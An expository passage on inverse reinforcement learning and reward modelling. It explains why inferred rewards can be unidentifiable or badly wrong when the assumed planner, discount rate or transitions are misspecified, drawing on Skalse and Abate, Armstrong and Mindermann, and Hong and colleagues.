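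Unlike basketball teams, which play each other repeatedly, an answer in a reward model's training data typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers provide N/2 comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts such data with a public chatbot arena, where people had compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times, so that each model took part in over 26,000 matches on average. When each answer is compared only once, a cycle among particular answers can't show up in the data.

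The network can still score every answer because it bases the scores on features that many answers share. If raters are inconsistent, the misfit is therefore likely to be spread thinly over thousands of unrelated pairs, where it looks like ordinary disagreement. Developers could look for cycles by asking raters to compare the same few answers in every combination, but that would leave less effort for new prompts.

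### Rewards that can fit any behaviour

Bradley–Terry sometimes fails visibly because it gives each item the same score in every comparison. In IRL, by contrast, the reward can often depend on the situation as well as the action. Such a reward can fit the decoy data by making B worth 0.62 more whenever the decoy is on the menu. It can even fit the cycle by making A worth 0.85 more than B when the choice is between A and B, and 0.85 less than C when the choice is between A and C.

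Skalse and Abate point out that an analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality can always find a reward that fits the behaviour, provided the person takes every action with positive probability. As in Rawat and Rust's extreme case, the analyst starts from the logarithm of each action's probability, which serves as its Q-value when β = 1. The analyst then subtracts the discounted value of the best that can follow to get the reward. This reward reproduces the behaviour exactly, whatever caused it.

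Forgotten passwords can lead a model to infer such a reward. Steinhardt and Evans imagine an algorithm that infers a person's goals from their laptop keystrokes. If the person keeps forgetting and resetting passwords, the algorithm might infer that they intend to. Suppose the person forgets and resets the password on 70 per cent of visits to a login page, but the model assumes they always know it. Being logged in is worth 10, and the discount rate γ is 0.9. Typing the password takes one step, so it has a Q-value of 9. Resetting it takes four steps, so it has a Q-value of 6.6. Under this model, with β = 1, the person should reset the password only 8 per cent of the time.

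To raise this to 70 per cent, the fit has to make resetting better than typing by ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. It can do this with a reward of 3.3 for clicking "reset", about a third of what being logged in is worth, or equally well with a penalty of 3.3 for typing the password. Both explanations fit perfectly, but they rely on an invented desire to reset or an invented dislike of typing, and leave out forgetting.

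A more restrictive model can reveal that something is wrong. If the model assumes that the person values only being logged in, and that this value can't be negative, it can't predict that they will choose the slower route, resetting their password, more than 50 per cent of the time. The analyst will see that this doesn't match the data. But if the value can be negative, the model again fits the data perfectly, with a value of −3.5. According to that model, the person dislikes being logged in and resets their password to delay it.

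### Mistakes about knowledge, abilities and plans

The login model was based on a false assumption about what the person knew. Steinhardt and Evans give several other examples of such mistakes, including the walk to the closed café. In most of them, the behaviour has more than one plausible explanation. Someone who takes a drug widely known not to work may believe it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects. These explanations imply different preferences, but the record shows only that the person took the pill.

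A model can also be wrong about what the person can do. If it includes an action that was never available, the person's failure to take it looks like a choice, and the analyst may infer that they care a lot about avoiding it. For example, someone who never takes the train because their town has no station would seem to dislike trains.

Even deciding what counts as an action involves assumptions. Steinhardt and Evans describe a pilot who is attacked in the cockpit and hits back by reflex. Software that labels this blow as an action will treat it as evidence of what the pilot values. IRL can't correct the label because its data don't include what happened in the pilot's mind.

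Long-term plans cause a different problem. Suppose someone spends 99 days on dull work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys dull work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could get all 100 right, but only if its other details are accurate. If it wrongly predicts that the person will take two days off, it gets 98 right and fits the behaviour less well than the model with the false explanation.

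The difference between the two becomes obvious when a shortcut to the goal appears. The person takes it, while the model that assumes they enjoy the work predicts that they will carry on as before. But the data may not include a shortcut, or even day 100. Steinhardt and Evans note that online services can record a student reading course notes day after day but are less likely to record the exam or the internship that follows. If the records stop at day 99, the model that assumes the person enjoys the work predicts every recorded day correctly.

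Steinhardt and Evans consider it reasonable, but not reliable, to expect a model that correctly represents people's goals to predict the details of their behaviour better. The argument for expecting this is that the way people work reveals their goals. As a warning, Steinhardt and Evans cite language modelling. According to linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, and researchers expected models built on that structure to predict text better. Models that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted it more accurately. This is only an analogy, but it shows that a model with a truer account of the underlying mechanism can predict less accurately than a model without one.

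Steinhardt had suggested a stricter standard, under which an inferred utility is good only if it also predicts what people would do in many situations that did not occur. This standard would expose the green badge, the outdoor tables and the supposed love of dull work as spurious causes, but it would miss a case described in his essay with Evans. Bob is a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects or expects to relapse whatever happens. The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour across a wide range of imagined situations, but so does the theory that he smokes out of addiction. Steinhardt and Evans therefore think that an AI assistant should not offer him cigarettes at random moments. People use what they know about addiction to choose between the two theories,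 and Steinhardt and Evans doubt that anyone can easily write that knowledge into a model.

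## Can more data, or a preference for simple explanations, reveal the true reward?

More data can help settle cases like Bob's smoking if the analyst already knows how the person turns wants into actions, because it can then reveal almost the whole reward. If the analyst has to infer that too, more data isn't enough, and preferring the simpler explanation probably doesn't help.

### What stays open when the behavioural model is right

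Some changes to a reward function don't affect behaviour, so nobody can detect them by watching. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues these changes for several kinds of data. The main ones are scaling, potential shaping and redistribution.

Scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. A perfectly rational person acts the same way whether the analyst writes their rewards in dollars or in cents. Under Boltzmann rationality, doubling the rewards and halving β changes no prediction, so the analyst can't infer the scale from choices without knowing β. This ambiguity is harmless unless someone compares the rewards of different people.

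Potential shaping adds amounts that cancel out over time. The analyst picks an arbitrary number Φ(s), the potential, for each state, and changes the reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ = 0.9 and a commuter sometimes stops at a café. If the café has a potential of 10 and all other places have 0, the new function contains a bonus of 9 for entering the café and a penalty of 10 for leaving it one step later. Discounted to the moment of entering, the penalty is 9, which cancels the bonus. Taken literally, this function describes someone who loves arriving at cafés and hates leaving them. That desire is spurious, but a planner with the same discount rate would never act on it. A planner with γ = 0.5 would act on it, because the penalty would be only 5 when discounted, leaving a net gain of 4 from stopping.

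Redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose an angler catches something on half of all fishing trips. The analyst can explain the trips with a reward of 10 for a catch and 0 for no catch, or the other way round, because both average 5. If someone then stocks the lake so that nine trips in ten succeed, a trip is worth 9 under one explanation and 1 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that this error has no limit, since a reward that fits all the old behaviour can give any average value to an action whose consequences have changed. An analyst can avoid the problem by letting rewards depend only on the state and the action, but then the model can't express the difference between wanting fish and wanting a quiet day out.

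If a person is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, their full policy determines their reward function except for shaping and redistribution. If the analyst sees only what happens, the rewards of events that never occur are also undetermined, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous states and actions. Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by a combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution. Uncertainty about shaping and redistribution therefore doesn't matter to an analyst who only wants to plan in the same environment with the same discount rate.

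Reporting a single reward function is often convenient, even when many fit a person's choices. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a normalisation to pick one of them. This makes the answer unique but adds no information about the person.

Choices can contain more information about the reward if the person makes mistakes. A perfectly rational person's choices show which action is best but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues find that if people's errors follow the Boltzmann formula, unlimited comparisons between stretches of behaviour determine the reward of every possible step, while error-free comparisons reveal much less because they only give an order. The extra information comes from the assumed link between error rates and reward gaps, such as the rule that 73 per cent agreement means a gap of one point. Skalse and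 colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise don't provide this information.

The remaining ambiguity can be harmful even with the right model. The person who plans to wait for $108 and then takes $100, for example, discounts hyperbolically. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that IRL generally can't infer enough about such a person's rewards to identify the correct optimal policy.

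### Watching the same person in different environments

Observing an agent in a new environment can distinguish between explanations that fit its behavior equally well in the old one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may find only x rewarding, or also a square y on the way. The experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, then y is valuable, and the distances indicate how its value compares with that of x.

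Amin and Singh assume that the agent is perfectly rational and that rewards depend only on the state. An experimenter who can build any environment can then recover the reward of every state, up to scaling and an added constant, in a short series of experiments. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose within each pair whether to stay or switch. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and the same method finds the worst. Then, for every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 30 per cent chance of the best state, the state being compared has a value of 0.3 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The experimenter finds the point of indifference by repeatedly halving the range of possible chances, for all states at once.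 With 100 states and a precision of one per cent, this takes about 20 experiments in total.

Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh also simulated mazes of 100 squares in which the experimenter could only move walls. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 point each and the rest were worth nothing. The best single-maze method misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5 points, so they recommend choosing a series of mazes that rules out as many reward functions as possible.

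*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that observing an agent in two environments can be enough to determine its reward up to a constant, if its choices are noisy in the way the maximum-entropy model assumes. With 100 states and four actions in each, there are 400 rewards to find. The policy provides only 300 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves 100 unknowns, one for each state, which correspond to the potential. A second environment provides another 300 numbers and adds only 100 unknowns. Only the constant remains unknown if the second environment differs enough from the first in its transitions or discount rate.

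Cao and colleagues attach rewards to states and actions, so in the café example the spurious bonus of 9 belongs to the act of walking towards the café. If the café closes and the same walk now leads straight to the office, a commuter with this reward would get the bonus without incurring the penalty of 10. If a real commuter stops walking that way, we can conclude that the bonus never existed. If the reward can also depend on where the walk ends, the bonus disappears when the café closes and the ambiguity remains, but it doesn't affect behaviour in either environment.

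Cao and colleagues' theorem also allows for no reward fitting both environments, in which case the analyst would know that something in the model is wrong. They add that errors in the estimated policies can have a large effect if the two environments are too similar.

Sometimes behaviour in a single environment is enough to identify the reward. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies noisy agents that act for a fixed number of steps in an environment without chance events. If every combination of state and action can eventually lead to every other, then with enough steps, behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant exactly when the environment is aperiodic, meaning that no number greater than one divides the lengths of all its loops. For example, a mouse that has to switch between two rooms at every step spends five steps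 of every ten-step run in each room, so its choices cannot show whether it prefers one of them. If the mouse can also stay where it is, some runs include more time in one room than the other, and the frequencies of these runs reveal the preference. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists who build mazes to let the mouse stand still.

Even when only one reward function fits the observed behaviour, it can be wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) considers experts who share a reward function but have different, unknown discount rates. In a toy environment with two experts, for every pair of discount rates that the researchers tried, exactly one reward function, up to a constant, reproduced the behaviour. About 40 per cent of these functions generalised poorly to new tasks. An analyst who assumed the wrong discount rates would have had no warning,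 because they would still have found a single reward function that fit the behaviour perfectly.

Discount rates are only one part of the planner. All these methods also assume that the experimenter knows how the agent makes decisions, and that the agent makes them the same way in every environment. They would infer the wrong reward for a person who panics in narrow mazes but not in wide ones.

### When the planner is unknown too

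Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the analyst knows the planner. They assume instead that the analyst knows the person's complete policy π, which states what the person would do in every situation and so contains all the data that anyone could collect by observation. The analyst has to find a planner p and a reward R that together produce this policy, so that p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a pair compatible with the policy.

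Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward is compatible with every policy under some planner. The proof uses a planner that outputs the given policy whatever reward it receives. So if the planner is unknown, behaviour alone can't rule out any reward. They see this as a case of David Hume's point that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

This matters to anyone who wants to act on the person's behalf. A plan's regret is how much less true reward it earns than the best possible plan. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that for every plan, there is a reward under which its regret is at least half the worst possible.

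Let R be the reward for which the best and worst plans are furthest apart, say by 100 points. If an assistant's plan falls 40 points short of the best under R, it is 60 points above the worst. Under the opposite reward, −R, the best and worst plans swap places, so the same plan falls 60 points short. These two shortfalls, or regrets, always add up to 100, so at least one of them is 50 or more. Since the analyst can't rule out either reward, no plan can guarantee a regret below 50.

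### Five explanations of one smoker

Suppose a woman smokes after every meal and tells anyone who asks that she wants to stop. Most people would conclude that she does want to stop but gives in to cravings. Armstrong and Mindermann's construction provides four other explanations of the same behaviour:

| Explanation | What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | To be free of cigarettes, though she enjoys them | Plans fairly well, but gives in to cravings |
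| Indifferent | Nothing, since every outcome is worth 0 | Does what she does whatever the reward |
| Greedy | To do exactly what she does: 1 point for each action she takes, 0 for any other | Always picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | To avoid exactly what she does: −1 point for each action she takes, 0 for any other | Always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |
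| Negated | The opposite of everything in the reasonable explanation | Reverses all her rewards, then acts as in the reasonable explanation |

All five explanations predict every cigarette and every conversation correctly. According to the greedy explanation, she wants to smoke and also wants to say the words "I want to stop". An assistant that believed this would hand her a lighter. One that believed the anti-greedy explanation would take away her cigarettes, but also keep her from eating and from phoning her friends, because she does those things too.

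Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. The greedy pair is the assumption of full rationality taken to its limit. If the analyst assumes that people never make mistakes and lets the reward depend on anything, whatever the person did must be what they wanted. Rawat and Rust's reward, the logarithm of how often someone takes each action, is the equivalent for noisy choices. The invented reward for clicking "reset" on the login page was a milder result of assuming rationality.

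### Why simplicity does not exclude them

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, and IRL researchers do the same. According to Amin and Singh, Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty that favours rewards of zero in most states. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers rewards that change over time and favours explanations with few changes. Both methods fix the planner first and use simplicity only to choose the reward.

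Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether simplicity could select the planner and the reward together. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). Given any other explanation that works, a very short program can produce the smoker's degenerate explanations from it.

Take a program that produces some compatible pair. Running its planner on its reward gives the policy. A few more lines turn the policy into a degenerate pair:

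- For the indifferent pair, write a planner that ignores its input and returns the policy, and add a reward of zero.
- For the greedy pair, write a reward that is 1 if the action matches the policy and 0 otherwise, and add a planner that picks the action with the highest reward.
- For the anti-greedy pair, put a minus sign in front of both parts of the greedy pair.

Suppose the simplest compatible pair needs a million bits and the additional lines need 200. Each degenerate pair then needs at most 1,000,200 bits, so the degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit (Armstrong and Mindermann's Proposition 7). Proposition 8 applies the minus signs to the reasonable pair. The negated pair is about as complex as the original, so we can't reliably use simplicity to distinguish a person's reward from its exact opposite.

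Both propositions depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could design a language in which the program for the reasonable pair is the single character "0" and all other pairs take extremely long programs. They exclude such languages by requiring that the extra steps, such as finding a maximum or adding a minus sign, take only short programs. Most ordinary programming languages meet this requirement, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Designing a language to favor the reasonable pair wouldn't solve the problem, because the designer would already have to know that pair.

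Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. A measure that counts running time would penalise the greedy pair, which runs the policy once for every available action, but the indifferent pair runs it only once. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a way to speed up the other pairs if the planner can read the reward's code. Penalising only complex rewards favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, while penalising only complex planners favours the greedy pair. If the planner and reward had to be equally complex, an analyst could still use the indifferent explanation in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

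### What remains a conjecture

The propositions don't rule out that the reasonable pair is the simplest. A standard simplicity prior halves the weight of a hypothesis for every extra bit of complexity, so if the reasonable pair were even ten bits simpler than its nearest rival, it would be about a thousand times as probable. The conclusion that simplicity favours the degenerate pairs therefore depends on Conjecture 9, that the reasonable pair is far from the simplest.

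Armstrong and Mindermann define "reasonable" as compatible with human judgments about rationality. They don't have a formal definition, which they note would probably solve the problem, so their arguments for the conjecture are mostly qualitative.

One argument is that a full account of someone's biases requires a lot of detail. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A complete planner must include how strong this effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it varies from person to person. The greedy pair needs none of this detail, because under it no choice is a mistake.

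But the policy already contains all of the behaviour, including every effect of irrelevant numbers on prices. The reasonable pair is more complex only if it needs information that the policy lacks. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does need such information, because someone has to decide which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and people disagree about this. They cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

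This shows that a reasonable pair has to settle questions that behaviour leaves open, but it doesn't show how many bits that takes. The smoker's policy includes what she would say about her own mistakes after a year of calm reflection. A short program might look up that assessment and build the rest from it. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that her assessment would depend on her history and on how someone asked the question, so the program would have to specify those as well. They also point out that thinkers have looked for a simple rule for thousands of years without success, which they call indicative but not a proof.

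The conjecture seems plausible, but it is the weakest part of the argument, and Proposition 8 doesn't depend on it. A difference of a few bits in length between the negated pair and the reasonable one comes from the programming language, which would be a strange basis for deciding whether someone wants to be healthy or ill.

### How people manage, and what they assume

People infer each other's aims all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and weren't learned from observation, because their theorems apply to human observers too. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Agreement alone doesn't show that the assumptions are true, since two observers who share a mistake will also agree.

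Even crude assumptions rule out many explanations. The negated and anti-greedy explanations fail if people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. The indifferent one fails if people would act differently if they wanted something else. The greedy explanation is harder to exclude, because a fully rational person is conceivable. To exclude it, the analyst could assume that people care about a limited number of things, such as health, money and company, rather than separately about each movement they make.

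Researchers have continued to study weaker assumptions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accept Armstrong and Mindermann's result for algorithms that learn the planner and reward together and prefer the simplest combination of the two. They doubt that anyone can completely remove ambiguity and misspecification from IRL, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

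More recent papers restrict the planner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers people who make mistakes at first but improve with experience. It proves guarantees for some versions of this assumption and shows that none are possible for others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) doesn't require any of the demonstrators to be optimal, but still finds that useless rewards, such as one that gives every action the same value, fit the data. One of its remedies is to choose the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy that the analyst knows or assumes to be much worse. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this is a normative assumption, because someone has to judge which policy is bad. Because recovering another player's exact reward can be impossible, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that leads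 to roughly the same strategic responses. It finds that even this can fail if the players' strategies never vary.

None of these results gets around the theorem, since each adds an assumption about the person. Asking people what they want, the most obvious suggestion, doesn't get around it either. A complete policy covers everything a person does, including what they say, so all five explanations already fit the smoker's statement "I want to stop."

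If the analyst assumes that people usually tell the truth about what they want, her words are evidence of what she wants. The greedy, indifferent and negated explanations are then hard to reconcile with "I want to stop". The anti-greedy explanation fits that statement, because it also implies that she is averse to smoking, but it doesn't fit her saying that she likes phoning her friends. Speech can therefore help a great deal when people tell the truth about their wants, but this can't be true of everything they say, because their accounts of their own values vary with details as small as the order of the questions.

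Observing how a person reasons would provide information that no policy contains. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls a bet by Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want to win his money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. The two rewards are opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, her code would show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. Even then, the analyst would have to trust that a variable named "card estimate" really is an estimate based on cards, and human brains don't have labelled variables.

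## How large an error can a small mistake about rationality cause?

Nobody has a complete theory of how people turn wants into actions, so any behavioural model will be at least slightly wrong. This would be manageable if slightly wrong models led to slightly wrong rewards, because analysts could then improve their models step by step. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that under certain assumptions a small error in the model causes only a small error in the reward. The two results are compatible. The papers measure errors differently and allow different rewards.

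### Which wrong models still give the right answer?

In Skalse and Abate's notation, an analyst who assumes that choices come from process f when they really come from g infers a reward R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R*), where R* is the true reward. The model f is robust to g if every such R_h is close enough to R*. Their 2023 paper uses two standards of closeness. The weaker one requires R_h and R* to have the same best policies. The stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters to a planner that can't find the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones.

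The definition also requires that f could have produced any behaviour that g produces, since otherwise there may be no R_h that satisfies the equation. No set of scores reproduces cyclic comparisons, so by definition the Bradley–Terry model isn't robust to them, but we can't use the theorems to work out how wrong the fitted scores will be. Skalse and Abate think the requirement matters less when a person never takes some action, because most sensible algorithms will treat that action as possible but very unlikely.

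Within these limits, the three standard models differ a good deal:

| Assumed model | R_h has the right best policies if | R_h ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | the person really is optimal | no general guarantee, even for an optimal person |
| Boltzmann rationality | the person's likeliest actions are always exactly the optimal ones, and no action has zero probability | the person is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
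| Maximum causal entropy | the behaviour maximises causal entropy for some reward with the same best policies | the person maximises causal entropy, with any weight on entropy |

The optimality model tolerates no misspecification. An analyst who uses it looks for a reward, R_h, that makes the observed behaviour optimal. If that behaviour wasn't optimal under the true reward, R*, then R_h and R* must have different optimal policies.

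The Boltzmann model handles occasional mistakes better, but it can still lead to a wrong reward. Suppose three lunches are worth 10, 9 and 0 points to someone who picks the best one 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent of the time. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 infers that the best lunch beats each of the others by ln(0.90 / 0.05) = 2.9 points, and that the other two are equally good. The inferred reward ranks the best lunch first, but if that lunch sells out, a planner using this reward will rate the 9-point lunch and the 0-point lunch equally.

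Some forgetful people also meet the condition for the Boltzmann model. The person who resets their password on 70 per cent of visits doesn't, because their most likely action is the slower one. If they forgot it on only 40 per cent of visits, they would usually type it, and a planner using the inferred reward would correctly choose typing. The inferred reward would still include a spurious reward of about 2 points for clicking "reset". This would do no harm until the website made resetting as quick as typing. The planner would then start resetting the password every time.

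In the Boltzmann model, a wrong β is the only mistake that leaves the full ranking intact, because it only rescales the inferred reward. The same is true of a wrong weight on entropy in the maximum-entropy model. That model has no simple rule about the most likely actions, because someone who values unpredictability may prefer a worse action that keeps more options open.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong transition rule. In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would lead to nearly correct policies. They couldn't check this, because under their two standards a reward is either right or wrong.

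### Measuring how wrong a reward is

Their 2024 paper replaces these standards with a distance between rewards. Subtracting one reward from the other would be a misleading way to measure it. Multiplying a reward by 100 changes its values a lot but doesn't change how it ranks policies. A tiny reward and its negative have almost equal values but rank all policies in opposite orders.

The STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distance avoids both problems. It replaces each reward with the smallest version that differs from it only by potential shaping and redistribution, which don't affect behaviour in the given environment, and rescales that version to a length of one. The STARC distance is half the straight-line distance between the two results. It is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders.

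Suppose someone picks a snack every day. One reward gives 2 points for an apple, 1 for a banana and 0 for crisps, and another gives 2 for an apple, 0 for a banana and 1 for crisps. The smallest equivalent versions are (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0), and their STARC distance is exactly 0.5. The apple is the best snack under both rewards. But if the first reward is the true one, a planner that uses the second would rate crisps every day as highly as an equal mix of apples and bananas. The mix is really worth 1.5 points a day, and crisps are worth nothing.

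Skalse and Abate show that a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, measured as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies. They consider 0.5 a very large distance and describe rewards this far apart as nearly orthogonal, meaning almost unrelated. This description is a little imprecise, because exactly orthogonal rewards have a distance of 0.71 by their formula, and 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

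With this distance, Skalse and Abate can state exactly which people the Boltzmann model works for. R_h is always within ε of R* only if the person acts just like a Boltzmann-rational person whose reward is within ε of R*. In the longer version of their paper, an ε of 0.05 lets the part of the reward that affects behaviour shift by about a tenth of its length. The condition is complete but hard to apply, because an analyst would need to know R* to check it, so Skalse and Abate also study some simpler kinds of mistake.

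### Almost the same behaviour from opposite rewards

In one simple kind of mistake, the model's predictions are slightly wrong but always close to what the person does. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any continuous model, this closeness doesn't guarantee that the inferred reward is good. A model is continuous if a small change in the reward causes only a small change in behaviour, as in the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models.

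A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 who values tea 0.01 points more than coffee chooses tea 50.25 per cent of the time. If they valued coffee 0.01 points more instead, they would choose tea 49.75 per cent of the time. These two rewards are opposites, at a STARC distance of 1, but the resulting behaviour differs by only half a percentage point. With weaker preferences, the difference would be even smaller. So however accurately a model predicts behaviour, the inferred reward can be as wrong as possible.

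Skalse and Abate concede that this example isn't very worrying by itself, because people rarely have rewards so close to zero. The tea drinker also loses only 0.01 points if an assistant always serves coffee. The STARC distance doesn't reflect how small this loss is, because it rescales every reward.

Excluding small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because potential shaping can make a reward as large as we like without affecting behaviour. A large reward may therefore still contain only a tiny preference for tea. Knowing that the preference itself is strong would help. If the person values one drink at least a point more than the other, they choose it at least 73 per cent of the time, so the analyst would infer the wrong favourite only if the observed frequency were off by at least 23 percentage points.

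### Why a slightly wrong discount rate can matter

Skalse and Abate show that if the assumed discount rate differs at all from the true one, no model that ignores potential shaping can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5. This includes all three standard models. The result holds whenever actions make some difference to what happens next.

Their example has a starting point, a stop on the way and a destination. A traveller can go straight to the destination or visit the stop first. As with the café, adding γ · x points for reaching the stop and subtracting x points for leaving it makes no difference to a traveller with the discount rate γ. For a planner with a different rate γ′, it changes the value of going to the stop by

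γ · x − γ′ · x = (γ − γ′) · x

Suppose Ann and Ben both have a discount rate of 0.95. Ann gets 1 point for going straight to the destination and nothing for anything else. Ben's reward is the same, except that he also gets 950 points for reaching the stop and loses 1,000 for leaving it. Because Ann and Ben behave identically, an analyst who believes their discount rate is 0.94 will infer the same reward for both. But at a rate of 0.94, Ben's reward makes the detour worth 950 − 940 = 10 points, so his best policy is to visit the stop, while Ann's is to go straight on. The inferred reward must therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

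The limit of 0.5 comes from making x extreme. Suppose x is a huge positive number for one person and a huge negative number for another. They still behave identically, but at the analyst's discount rate their rewards rank policies in almost opposite orders. Their rewards are then about 1 apart, so any reward the analyst infers must be at least about 0.5 from one of them.

The theorem holds however close the two discount rates are, but the closer they are, the stranger the rewards have to be. Ben's reward favours the detour only if (γ − γ′) · x is more than 1, so x has to be above 100 if the rates differ by 0.01, and above 10,000 if they differ by 0.0001. Someone could have such large and precisely balanced likes and dislikes, but there is no reason to think that ordinary people do. However, analysts rarely know the discount rate to within 0.01. Skalse and Abate note that researchers' estimates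 of how people discount the future cover a fairly large range.

An analyst who knows something about the person's reward may be able to exclude people like Ben. The 2023 paper gives an extreme case in which the person cares about only one transition, such as arriving at the destination. The discount rate then has no effect on which policies are best, so a wrong rate does no harm. But the analyst has to be sure the true reward is this simple.

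Assuming the wrong transition rules causes a similar problem. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, a robot moves around a grid. When the floor is slippery, pressing "right" moves it straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal chances. When the floor is dry, it moves straight right. One possible reward gives 1 point for any move to the right. Another takes away 1 point for a straight move right and gives 2 for a diagonal one. Under both, moves to the left earn the same amounts with the opposite sign. On the slippery floor, pressing "right" is worth 1 point on average under either reward, so the robot behaves the same way. On a dry floor, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left. An analyst who watches the robot on the slippery floor but thinks the floor is dry can't tell which reward is the true one.

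Here too, a small mistake causes a large error only when the rewards are extreme. If the analyst is wrong by 0.01 about the chance of one of two outcomes, the rewards for those outcomes have to differ by 100 points for the mistake to change the action's average value by 1 point.

### When the error has an upper limit

Hong and colleagues also begin with a negative result. They describe the reward by one or more numbers θ, such as how much the person values reaching a goal, and measure the error in the behavioural model by the KL divergence between the person's policy and the assumed one. Their Theorem 2 shows that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, for any data set and any assumed model, one can construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but for whom the squared error in the inferred θ is more than half the largest possible.

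The example amounts to a person setting a dial anywhere between 0 and 1. Their preference is described by θ, and they want low settings if θ is near 0 and high settings if it is near 1. The analyst assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational, but people with a θ below 0.001 are actually a billion times more likely than that model predicts to choose a setting in a tiny range next to 1. When the analyst sees one of these people set the dial to 1, they infer a θ near 1, which is almost as wrong as possible. The range can be so narrow that the person's policy is practically the same as the assumed one.

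Hong and colleagues don't expect this to happen in practice. The construction is contrived because it starts from the recorded actions and assumes a person with a bias for exactly those actions. If the range is narrow enough, such a person would almost never choose a setting within it.

Their Theorem 3 excludes these cases by assuming that policies are strongly log-concave. This means that if we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve bends downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least some positive number c. Each action then fits one value of θ best, and fits other values less and less well the further away they are. Under this assumption,

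expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) · average KL divergence

where the average covers the situations that the person actually encounters.

With unlimited data, a short argument gives this limit. At the true θ, the misfit between the assumed model and the data equals the divergence. Misfit can't be negative, so the fitted θ reduces it by at most the divergence. If the true θ is a distance d from the fitted one, the curvature makes its misfit larger by at least (c / 2) · d², so d² is at most 2 / c times the divergence. Hong and colleagues assume that both the person's policy and the model are log-concave, but this argument needs that assumption only for the model, where the analyst can check it.

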